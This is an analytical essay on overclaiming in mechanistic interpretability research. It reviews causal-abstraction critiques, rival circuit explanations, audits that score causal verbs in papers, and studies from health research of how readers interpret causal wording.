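With a linear mapping, the score for a 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in line with its performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. Restricting the mapping therefore helps, and it has the same rationale as using linear probes. Sutter and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this restriction because they know of no principle for deciding when linear mappings are appropriate. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, as if the mapping had learned part of the task. The false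 direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the Mary and John task was also linear.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem in their reply. They agree that, with unrestricted mappings, a network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, because the mapping would let someone control the network as the algorithm describes. But they think such a mapping lacks explanatory value, which depends on whether it still works for new inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, the same algorithm should predict what the child does with arrows.

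When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. The mapping had passed on the familiar names, and testing on new ones revealed the failure. The minimal sense of "implements" is a poor default for a research paper, though it may be useful as a theory of computation. If a model implements every algorithm that solves the task, readers learn nothing from the verb until the paper names the permitted mappings.

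Running the same search on an untrained network is another easy safeguard, as it is for SAE labels. If the search finds the algorithm there too, the result in the trained model may be spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for interpretability in general. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions.

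### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can arise even without flexible mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it, each a part of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest was deleted. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates.

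One activation pattern can support two labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.25 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.75.

Interventions can rule out some of these labels. An OR gate treats 0.5 and 1 as equivalent, so if swapping them changes the network's output, the label "OR" leaves something out. But interventions don't always single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

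As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

These counts overstate the disagreement in some ways. With only three neurons per layer, the 85 circuits must share most of their parts. Méloux and colleagues also treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can run several copies at once, as the pizza networks did. They also required every variable to be 0 or 1, so the invented neuron above could be an OR or an AND gate but not a count of the inputs that are on, which is what it most obviously is. Still, the perfect mappings for two different algorithms do conflict if each algorithm is presented as the way this network computes XOR.

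We don't know how far the result extends to language models. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations too. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

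When the evidence supports several explanations, researchers have three main ways to respond. They can narrow the class of explanations, such as by preferring the smallest circuit, though Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They can add interventions, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends when a network contains several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behaviour. Or they can accept the whole set of explanations and report what they have in common. Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class and compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. The size of the class depends on which experiments the researcher can run.

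Reporting the whole class of circuits is usually the most honest choice, and it can support a strong claim. If all 85 circuits included a particular neuron, "every circuit that computes XOR includes this neuron" would be a stronger claim than any description of a single circuit.

### Two accounts of how networks compose permutations

Researchers have also published rival explanations. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The shuffles of five cards form another, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues generalised the clock to such groups. They proposed that a network turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads off the result. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them amounts to adding angles.

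Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on permutations and proposed a different mechanism based on cosets. Cosets are equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. For example, one block might contain every shuffle that brings the third card to the top. On this account, the network computes the answer from the blocks its inputs belong to, without multiplying matrices.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute to argue for better checking of interpretability research. Both papers had passed peer review. Only when a later paper by Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into one framework did it become clear that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues tell the story briefly and to support a case for reform, but the outcome fits the history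 of modular addition. Evidence that a network has the structure one algorithm predicts is not evidence against another algorithm that predicts much of the same structure. Saying that the network "implements matrix multiplication" therefore excluded the coset account, which "consistent with matrix multiplication" would have allowed.

### "A circuit", "the circuit" and "implements"

Calling a set of components "a circuit" for a task, rather than "the circuit", requires relatively little evidence. It is enough that the set reproduces the model's behaviour on stated inputs when everything else is ablated by a stated method, and that removing the set does more damage than removing a comparable random one.

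"The circuit" is fine when it refers to one the paper has already introduced. Otherwise it implies that there is only one, and supporting that requires a search for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively because their networks had a handful of neurons, and they found many circuits. An exhaustive search isn't feasible in a language model, but researchers can repeat their own search with different methods and starting points and report which components recur. Until they have done so, "a circuit" is the better phrase.

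To justify saying that a model implements an algorithm, the algorithm has to be specific enough to predict what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. The paper should name the class of mappings it allowed and report interchange accuracy on inputs not used to find the mapping. The same search should do much worse on an untrained network, and the algorithm should predict the model's behaviour better than a plausible alternative does on inputs where the two disagree. Tracing the steps in the weights strengthens the claim a great deal, because the claim then depends less on the choice of mapping. Nanda and colleagues' evidence is good enough to say that their network implements the clock algorithm to a close approximation. Few claims about large models have comparable support. If a linear mapping gives an interchange accuracy of 85 per cent, it is accurate to write that "the model's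 behaviour matched the algorithm in 85 per cent of swaps under a linear mapping", whether or not the remaining 15 per cent follow some other algorithm.

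## How often does the wording go beyond the evidence?

To count overclaims, someone has to judge how much each experiment can establish and how much the wording of each claim asserts. Joshi and colleagues did this for 186 claims in a pilot study, published in February 2026 as part of their argument for stating interpretability claims in causal terms. For about half of the claims, a reader could take the wording to assert more than the method supports. That figure depends heavily on who codes the claims and on where a few common verbs are placed on the causal ladder.

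### How the pilot study scored a claim

Joshi and colleagues chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to cover the main kinds of interpretability research, such as circuit discovery, locating facts in a model, SAE analysis and steering. The papers came from the main machine learning and language conferences, their workshops, and preprints. Because the sample wasn't random, the percentages only suggest what the rest of the field is like.

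Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the first round of coding under human supervision. It read each paper, copied out the empirical claims and gave each claim two numbers. The method's level was 1 for observation (probing, for example), 2 for intervention (patching, ablation, steering), and 3 for causal scrubbing, tests of necessity and proofs of uniqueness. The claim's level depended on its wording. "Predicts" and "is decodable" counted as 1, "causally affects" and "mediates" as 2, and "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" as 3. The score was then

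gap = max(0, claim level − method level)

Applied to subject-verb agreement, the codebook gives these scores:

| Evidence | Wording | Method level | Claim level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Number is decodable from layer 8" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation | "Ablating these heads makes agreement worse" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Activation patching | "These heads perform agreement" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Probe | "Layer 8 encodes number" | 1 | 3 | 2 |

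A paper that patches a head and reports only a correlation also scores 0, because the formula ignores understatement.

### The results

One claim was purely conceptual and had no method to score. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap, 76 (41.1 per cent) had a gap of one level and 23 (12.4 per cent) had a gap of two. Overall, 53.5 per cent had a gap, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 44 to 63. Joshi and colleagues calculated the interval by redrawing the 50 papers at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the rate each time. They redrew whole papers because claims from the same paper tend to be similar. The interval covers uncertainty from the selection of papers but doesn't account for how another coder might have scored the claims.

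In the pilot study, 53.3 per cent of claims in abstracts had a gap between wording and evidence, as did 52.9 per cent of claims elsewhere, so lack of space, which authors sometimes blame for strong wording in abstracts, has little support as an explanation. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery (64 per cent, 16 papers) and lowest in applied papers (35 per cent, seven papers). With so few papers, the difference may not hold up in a larger sample, but it is plausible, because a paper about a circuit has to make claims about what the model does, while a paper about a monitoring tool can describe the tool, for example by reporting that "probes fail to generalise".

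Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the rate as a measure of how unreliable the findings are. They attribute the mismatches to the field's "nascent terminological infrastructure" and call each one a "potential" gap. They wanted to measure the conclusion that a hurried reader, or a policymaker citing the abstract, might draw. One of their anonymous examples is a paper on reverse-engineering a learned algorithm. They scored its wording one or two levels above its methods, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings. The coders also looked up whether other researchers had replicated each claim, but Joshi and colleagues do not report whether claims with gaps were replicated less often. The pilot study therefore provides no evidence that strongly worded findings fail more often than cautious ones.

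The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, whose website has two versions of the abstract. One refers to "causal language that outruns the evidence" and the other to "causal interpretations that outrun the evidence". The second wording fits the pilot study better because the interpretations could be the author's or the reader's. Neither abstract gives figures from the pilot study, so neither revises those in the preprint's appendix.

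### Would another coder find the same gaps?

To check the coding, Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims, codebook and worked examples to eight language models with a fixed prompt. Seven of them scored all 186 claims and one scored 166. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6 per cent (Mistral Large), a wider range than the published interval. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 per cent of claims, down 11.6 percentage points from its first round. Joshi and colleagues say they expected this, because in the first round the model could search for papers and humans helped to refine the coding. Those differences may well have made the first round more accurate, but they also mean that the headline figure comes from an interactive session that nobody else can repeat exactly.

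They measured agreement among the seven complete sets of codes with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before seeing the data, Joshi and colleagues set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for method levels, which met the threshold, but only 0.56 for claim levels, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.62. All seven models gave the same method level to 69.9 per cent of claims, but the same claim level to only 34.4 per cent.

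The models' average scores suggest that they disagreed about gaps mainly because they interpreted the sentences differently. They largely agreed about what patching or probing can establish, with average method levels between 1.62 and 1.78. Average claim levels ranged more widely, from 2.12 for GPT-5.2 to 2.56 for Mistral Large, and the three models with the highest average claim levels also found the most gaps. Different interpretations are to be expected when verbs have both a weak and a strong reading.

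Human coders might agree more or less than the models did. The models were trained on overlapping collections of text, including interpretability papers, so they may interpret claims in similar ways. Joshi and colleagues describe the models' agreement as a consistency check, not proof of validity. Humans had a limited part in the checking. They set up a comparison of 43 claims with the 12 papers they came from, and 84 per cent needed no correction. Most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. The appendix also mentions human coding of about 25 claims from the worked examples, but does not report how often the humans and the models agreed. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 34 or 66 per cent is closer to the rate that interpretability researchers would find.

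### Where "encodes" belongs

Some of the uncertainty comes from the study's own definitions. Its codebook puts "encodes" at level 3, but its closing checklist for authors uses "X encodes Y" as the example for the lowest level. If a researcher trains a probe and writes "layer 8 encodes number", the claim matches the method under the checklist but has a gap of two levels, the largest possible, under the codebook.

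Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that authors often use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". Yet they give a probe described with "encodes" as the typical two-level gap. They do not report how many of the 23 two-level gaps involve this verb, so readers can't tell how many would remain if the coders had followed the checklist.

Interchange interventions, the swaps that researchers use to test a proposed algorithm, also appear at two levels, level 2 in the codebook and level 3 in the checklist. The codebook also raises a claim to level 3 if it uses the phrase "the circuit", because the definite article implies that no other circuit performs the task. But another appendix of the same paper explains that mistaking one circuit for the only one is a failure to rule out alternatives, which can happen at any level, and not a mismatch of levels. That seems right, because a researcher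 who searched a small network exhaustively and found a single circuit would have good grounds for writing "the circuit", even if every test was an ordinary ablation.

Joshi and colleagues tried a more lenient count. They removed the 12 of the 99 gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, and the rate fell to 47.0 per cent. They conclude that the true figure lies between 47 and 54 per cent, "depending on coding assumptions". That conclusion is too confident, because the rate ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across models with the same codebook.

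The codebook scores "may encode" as if it were "encodes" and records the hedge only as lower confidence. This seems to make little difference to the rate, because the coder noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. Dropping those three would lower the rate to 51.9 per cent.

Qualifications elsewhere in a paper could matter more. A paper with "the circuit" in its abstract and "other circuits may exist" in its discussion gets the same score as a paper that never mentions other circuits. Scoring the sentence by itself is a reasonable way to judge what someone will take from the abstract, but an unfair way to judge what the authors claim in the paper as a whole. The pilot study has no data on how many of the 99 claims come with such a qualification.

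### Can rerunning a network answer a counterfactual question?

A more basic objection concerns the line between levels 2 and 3, because no method in the sample reached level 3, so every claim with a level-3 verb automatically had a gap between wording and evidence. Of the 186 claims, 36 used level-1 methods and 150 used level-2 methods.

Most of the gaps run from level 2 to level 3, where the evidence is an intervention but the codebook treats the claim as counterfactual. Only the 36 claims with level-1 evidence could have a two-level gap, and 23 did. At most 13 claims could therefore have a gap from level 1 to level 2, so at least 63 of the 76 one-level gaps run from level 2 to level 3. If the two upper levels counted as one, only the 36 claims that rest on observation could have a gap, and the overall rate would be between 12.4 and 19.5 per cent.

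In medicine, the two upper levels really do differ. Suppose half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing, and the same patients would recover either way. Or perhaps half the patients recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. The trial's averages are identical in both cases. But consider a patient who took the drug and recovered. In the first case this patient would have recovered anyway, and in the second they would not. The answer depends on something about the patient that the trial didn't observe:

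outcome = f(treatment, u)

where u stands for everything unobserved. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. A researcher infers u from what happened, changes the treatment, and recalculates the outcome with u held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues apply this method to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have written if its layer-5 activation had come from "The Colosseum is in". In their view, patching makes the change, which is the second step, but lacks the causal model needed for the first and third. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals.

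A trained network, however, has no u. Its weights and its input determine every activation and every logit, and researchers have access to both. If the model picks its words at random from the probabilities, the random seed plays the part of u, and a researcher can save the seed and use it again. The counterfactual output is then simply

y(h ← h′, x₀) = the output of rerunning input x₀ with h′ in place of h

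The network's own code serves as the model of causes that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

The objection therefore holds when a claim specifies the input, the activation and the change made to it. A researcher who ran the Colosseum patch and got "Rome" can write that the model would have answered "Rome" with that activation, because the experiment tested exactly that. Researchers who published only an average could find such answers in the same data.

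Joshi and colleagues' best reply is that a counterfactual needs a justified account of what stays fixed. The answer to "What would the model have written if head 9.9 had given a different output?" can differ between path patching, which freezes the other heads, and ordinary patching, which doesn't. But both answers are computable, and researchers only have to state which question they asked. A patient's unobserved constitution is a different kind of problem, because careful wording can't reveal it.

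The reply is stronger when the claim is about a concept. The Colosseum activation may carry information about the building's age or shape as well as its city, and rerunning the network doesn't show which of these made the difference. But this is a doubt about whether the activation is labeled correctly, and it also applies to an average over many sentences, so it doesn't separate level 3 from level 2.

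A correct counterfactual can also mislead about causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that counterfactual theories of causation deal poorly with effects that have several independently sufficient causes. If a network outputs max(a, b) and both are 1, the output would be the same without a, even though a is one of two things keeping it at 1. Mueller, who also co-wrote the pilot study, adds that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Changing one head may change a second, and changing the second may change the output, yet changing the first may leave the output unchanged. A series of true counterfactuals therefore doesn't necessarily establish a mechanism.

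Level 3 in the codebook combines three kinds of claim: what would have happened in one run, whether a component is necessary or unique, and what an activation represents or a set of heads computes. Patching can settle the first kind for a specified change, but it usually can't settle the other two. Many of the 63 or more gaps between levels 2 and 3 may be real overstatements, such as "these heads perform the task" in a paper that doesn't show how the heads do it. They would be overstatements because the experiment leaves other explanations open, and moving from interventional to counterfactual evidence would not by itself rule those out.

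The rate changes as follows with the choices discussed so far:

| How one counts | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues' main result | 53.5% |
| Leaving out claims with a noted hedge | 51.9% |
| Leaving out gaps that rest only on "the" or a conventional verb | 47.0% |
| Eight models with a fixed prompt | 34.4% to 65.6% |
| Treating levels 2 and 3 as one | 12.4% to 19.5% |

The last row includes the cases most likely to mislead, in which a paper uses a causal verb for something its authors only observed. Some of these may still be harmless if the verb is "encodes" and the paper makes clear that it means "decodable".

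### Do papers state their assumptions?

In an audit published in May 2026, Lin and Liu checked whether papers stated their assumptions, rather than scoring their verbs. They looked for the assumptions under which an experiment would support one explanation and exclude the others. For example, a patching experiment supports a claim about the pathway a model normally uses only if the patch doesn't activate a usually dormant one. Econometricians routinely state such assumptions, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They object to papers that offer a validation score instead. A faithfulness score of 87 per cent measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

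In their first audit, one coder reviewed ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction, patching and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state any. Three included a partial test of how sensitive their conclusions were, and none included a test that could have refuted an assumption. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without a separate statement of assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading patches and a study of the reliability of causal probing, kept scores and assumptions apart. Both were written to expose weaknesses in a method.

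For the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. They agreed that 19 papers substituted a validation score for a statement of assumptions and disagreed about seven more, so the count is 19 without the disputed papers and 26 with them. On the lower count, all six SAE papers made the substitution, but only two of the seven patching papers did. Lin and Liu suggest that published criticism of patching has made its users more careful, which is plausible, but seven papers are too few to show it.

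The second audit is seriously flawed because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method. An abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 papers had one was almost certain whatever the papers contained. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders did not read full texts, yet they present this result as the most robust part of the audit. Only the ten-paper audit, which included a search of the main texts, provides real evidence on whether papers have such a section.

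Reading abstracts probably also inflated the count of substitutions. An abstract often has room for a score but not for a list of assumptions. A paper that reports its faithfulness score in the abstract but waits until page five to discuss what could go wrong would look like a substitution.

The coders often disagreed, too. Lin and Liu report Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

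κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on whether an abstract disclosed assumptions for 57 per cent of papers. They would have agreed on about 42 per cent by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.26. They agreed on substitution for 77 per cent of papers, with a kappa of 0.43. A further coder who went through the 30 papers agreed even less with the settled codes, with a kappa of 0.08 for disclosure and 0.25 for substitution.

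Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because coders would easily recognise a clearly stated assumption. This has some merit, but coders who have to guess a paper's contents from its abstract will also disagree, however clearly the paper states its assumptions. High agreement that the assumptions were missing would also have counted in favour of the thesis, so few outcomes could have counted against it.

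Lacking a section on identification assumptions is also a minor fault by itself. Interpretability has no convention of listing these assumptions, as econometrics does, so authors may discuss the same concerns under "limitations" or beside the relevant experiment. The six papers with a partial discussion seem to have done something like this. The four papers with no stated assumptions are better evidence for Lin and Liu's complaint.

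Lin and Liu describe some of the audited papers incorrectly. Wang and colleagues tested every attention head in GPT-2 small and arrived at a circuit of 26, but Lin and Liu write that they patched ten. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a web page on judging such claims, also gives the number as 26. Lin and Liu also describe Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE study by Bricken and colleagues, as attributing behaviour to features in GPT-2, but it studied a small one-layer transformer.

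They also write that Makelov and colleagues "assumed the patched subspace was the sole driver of the effect". But that paper's main point was that a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for never engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues published a year earlier, and had reported that backup heads take over when the name movers are removed, which is at least a closely related problem.

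These mistakes matter for judgements that depend on close reading, such as whether a paper treats a score as causal support, but not for whether a paper has a section on assumptions, which anyone can check by opening it.

### From examples to counts

Complaints about overclaiming are older than most of the papers in either audit. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticised papers for failing to separate explanation from speculation and for using technical terms that appeal because of their everyday meanings. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their main cases were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a network, and studies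 of single neurons. Both papers came before most work on circuits and SAEs in language models, and both argued from selected examples, so they could show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024. About a fifth of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability. According to the model's answers, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Humans checked 25 of the answers and agreed with 88 per cent of them. The model was used to record what papers claim, not to judge whether the claims are sound, and this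 is an easier task than placing verbs on a ladder. The result resembles Lin and Liu's complaint, since many papers report a score and few define what it is supposed to establish. But it supports that complaint only indirectly, because a definition of a good explanation isn't the same as an identification assumption.

The two interpretability audits also measure different things, so a paper can do well on one and badly on the other. A paper could use "causally affects" after a patching experiment, which the pilot study counts as no gap, without mentioning any assumptions. Another could use "encodes" and then list everything that would have to be true to justify the verb. Both audits accept each paper's experimental results without checking them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes a complementary check that examines how researchers carried out the work as well as how they describe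 it, to find errors that a reader of the paper alone would miss.

The audits are good evidence that strong causal verbs are common in interpretability papers, in the body as well as the abstract, and that some of the field's best-known papers leave important assumptions unstated. They do not establish a reliable rate at which claims go beyond their evidence. The estimate ranges from a third to two thirds depending on the coder, and drops below a fifth if interventions and counterfactuals are treated as one level, so "half" is too precise. Neither audit supports the claim that half of interpretability findings are unreliable. Both audits also rely on a coder's judgement of what a reader might conclude from a sentence, and neither includes data from readers.

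## Do readers notice the difference between stronger and weaker verbs?

Careful wording helps only if readers take "is decodable from" and "uses" to mean different things. Health researchers have tested whether readers distinguish a similar pair, "is associated with" and "causes". The distinction matters in their field because many health studies observe people without changing what they eat, drink or take.

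### A scale with more steps than readers notice

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Where a study had found only a correlation, the researchers placed the main claim of each text on a seven-step scale. The two lowest steps are for texts that make no claim about a relationship or deny one. The table shows the other five steps and how readers grouped similar phrases in the later experiments reported in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017).

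| Step | Example | Readers' grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Correlational | "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" | Weakest |
| 4. Ambiguous | "Drinking wine linked to cancer risk" | Weakest |
| 5. Conditional | "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" | Weakest |
| 6. Can cause | "Drinking wine can increase cancer risk" | Middle |
| 7. Unconditional | "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" | Strongest |

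Sumner and colleagues counted a press release as exaggerated if its claim was on a higher step than the paper's, so they didn't count overstatement already in the paper. By this measure, 33 per cent of the 182 press releases about correlations were exaggerated. When a press release was exaggerated, 81 per cent of the news stories were too, compared with 18 per cent when it wasn't. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found exaggeration in 27 per cent of them. The figures for news stories were similar, at 82 and 16 per cent. Neither study found that exaggerated press releases got significantly more coverage.

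In Adams and colleagues' four experiments, participants rated or ranked headlines by how strongly they implied that one thing caused another. Participants distinguished "increases" from "can increase", and both from the weaker phrases. But they didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "associated with", although the first raises the possibility of a cause and the second only reports a pattern.

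How much exaggeration a study finds therefore depends on whether its scale ranks claims by their logical strength or by how readers interpret them. Fradera (2017) reports that only about a fifth of the 2014 cases still counted as exaggerated when the definition followed readers' likely interpretations. Joshi and colleagues' count of overclaims in interpretability similarly depends on whether interventions and counterfactuals are treated as separate levels. A logical scale is sometimes better, since a researcher planning the next experiment needs to know whether a claim is a causal hypothesis or a correlation. But a scale that counts differences readers don't notice is a poor measure of how much the wording misleads them.

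### A trial of reworded press releases

The link between press releases and news is itself a correlation, and an exciting topic might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested claims that matched the evidence, such as "increases" for an experiment and "may increase" or "is associated with" for a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse the suggestions.

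News headlines matched the evidence 56 per cent of the time when the researchers had tried to adjust the claims and 52 per cent of the time when they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62 and 60 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The rewording had little chance to affect the news, because only 35 of the 144 press releases assigned to have their claims adjusted ended up with an adjusted claim, and only nine press releases had a new headline. Of the rest, 55 already matched the evidence, 30 made no causal claim, and 24 had their changes rejected by press offices. When the researchers instead compared press releases by their final wording, 60 per cent of news headlines matched the evidence after well-matched press releases, compared with 32 per cent after the others. This comparison isn't randomised,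 because the press offices had partly decided which press releases were well matched.

In the trial, 55 per cent of press releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to adjust the claims, so there is no sign that caution reduces publicity. But the trial measured what journalists wrote, not what their readers understood.

### Hearing a cause in "is associated with"

*Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) used invented words so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants read sentences such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and chose which of the two was more likely to cause the other. If the sentence suggested no cause, the answers should have split evenly, but 77 per cent chose the second thing as the cause. In another study, the answers for "is associated with" split about evenly, but when the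 first thing was "associated with" a higher risk of the second, 87 per cent chose the first as the cause.

Both studies forced participants to pick a cause. A third study let participants answer that another factor was related to both things and that neither directly affected the other. Participants still typically inferred a cause from "associated with an increased risk of". For plain "associated with", 47 per cent chose a causal answer. The evidence that people infer causes is therefore strong for the longer phrase and mixed for the shorter one.

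Readers of a real abstract have more to go on than one sentence. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes an experiment by Calvin Isch and colleagues (2026) in which 1,105 American graduates read abstracts from leading social science journals. The studies had measured everything at a single point in time, so they couldn't establish causes by themselves, but their abstracts used causal language. Participants summarised the findings in their own words, and software classified the summaries:

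| What participants read | Summaries that made a causal claim |
|---|---|
| The original abstract | 71.3% |
| The original with a note that the study could not by itself establish causes | 64.2% |
| A version rewritten in associational language | 49.6% |

The rewriting had a statistically significant effect, but the note did not. Verbs evidently affect what readers take away, but half of the participants still described a cause after reading an abstract that claimed none. The researchers also asked participants whether changing one thing would change the other, and neither the note nor the rewriting made a detectable difference to their answers.

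On a familiar topic, existing beliefs can affect readers' agreement with a claim far more than its wording does. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University in which people agreed at similar rates that Tylenol "causes" autism, "increases risk" of it and has "a mere link" to it. Only graduates were less willing to accept "causes". *Republicans much more likely to think Tylenol in pregnancy is tied to autism* (Dolan, 2026) reports that political party mattered far more than the wording. However, similar rates of agreement don't show that people thought the different wordings meant the same thing.

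### Readers with research training

*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 142 people, mostly psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students. Each participant read abstracts of two invented non-experimental studies. One abstract used "causes" and the other "predicts", and the researchers varied which study got which verb. Both abstracts ended by recommending changes to schooling that would help only if the relationship was causal.

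Participants rated the study design 3.24 out of 5 on average when the abstract used "predicts" and 2.80 when it used "causes", although the designs were the same. They also rated the support for the recommendation slightly higher with "predicts" (2.24 against 2.07), but this difference was not statistically significant in some smaller samples. The weaker verb seems to have made readers less critical of the studies without making them more doubtful about the causal conclusion.

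When Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues asked how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language, 63 participants correctly answered one, but 53 answered both. The researchers suspect that many of the 53 took "predicts" to be at least partly causal. Some may not have been paying attention.

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) found similar differences among raters with graduate training, many of them epidemiologists. Of 47 raters, 26 thought the word "associate" carried at least some causal meaning. When two raters independently used a four-point scale to judge how strongly a sentence from an abstract implied a cause, they agreed only 35 per cent of the time (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.29).

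Sumner and colleagues' coders agreed much better, with an average kappa of 0.88 across everything they coded. They had example phrases for each step of the scale, and matching a sentence to an example is easier than deciding what the sentence implies. A detailed codebook can produce good agreement about a scale that readers don't share. The language models in Joshi and colleagues' study also often disagreed about the wording of interpretability claims. Haber and colleagues' result suggests that human experts may not settle the disputed cases easily.

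### From original study to recommendation

A claim can also get stronger when other people cite it. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) traced claims in four sets of diabetes guidelines back to the research they cited. Of the 300 statements sampled, 114 were causal, and 31 of these expressed stronger causation than any of the cited studies.

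Of 83 recommendations in the guidelines, 29 depended on stronger causal claims than any of their supporting statements made. One advised doctors to consider the principles of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, to change patients' behaviour. Its strongest supporting statement was only that patients' motivation depends partly on how likely and how serious they think an illness is.

Such a jump can be justified. Several studies together can support a stronger claim than any of them makes alone, and the ratings compared only the wording. Some of the original researchers may have described their results more weakly than the evidence required, as many medical journals encourage.

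### Should journals restrict causal verbs?

*Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reports that JAMA, a leading medical journal, allows causal language only for randomised trials, and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it for observational studies. A manuscript editor describes constantly having to remove such language from observational papers in *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, published on AMA Style Insider.

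The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán criticised this practice in a 2018 commentary, *The C-Word*. He regards the approved words as euphemisms. If researchers want to know whether a treatment works, calling the answer an "association" doesn't change the question but makes it vaguer, which invites mistakes in the analysis and loose interpretations of the result.

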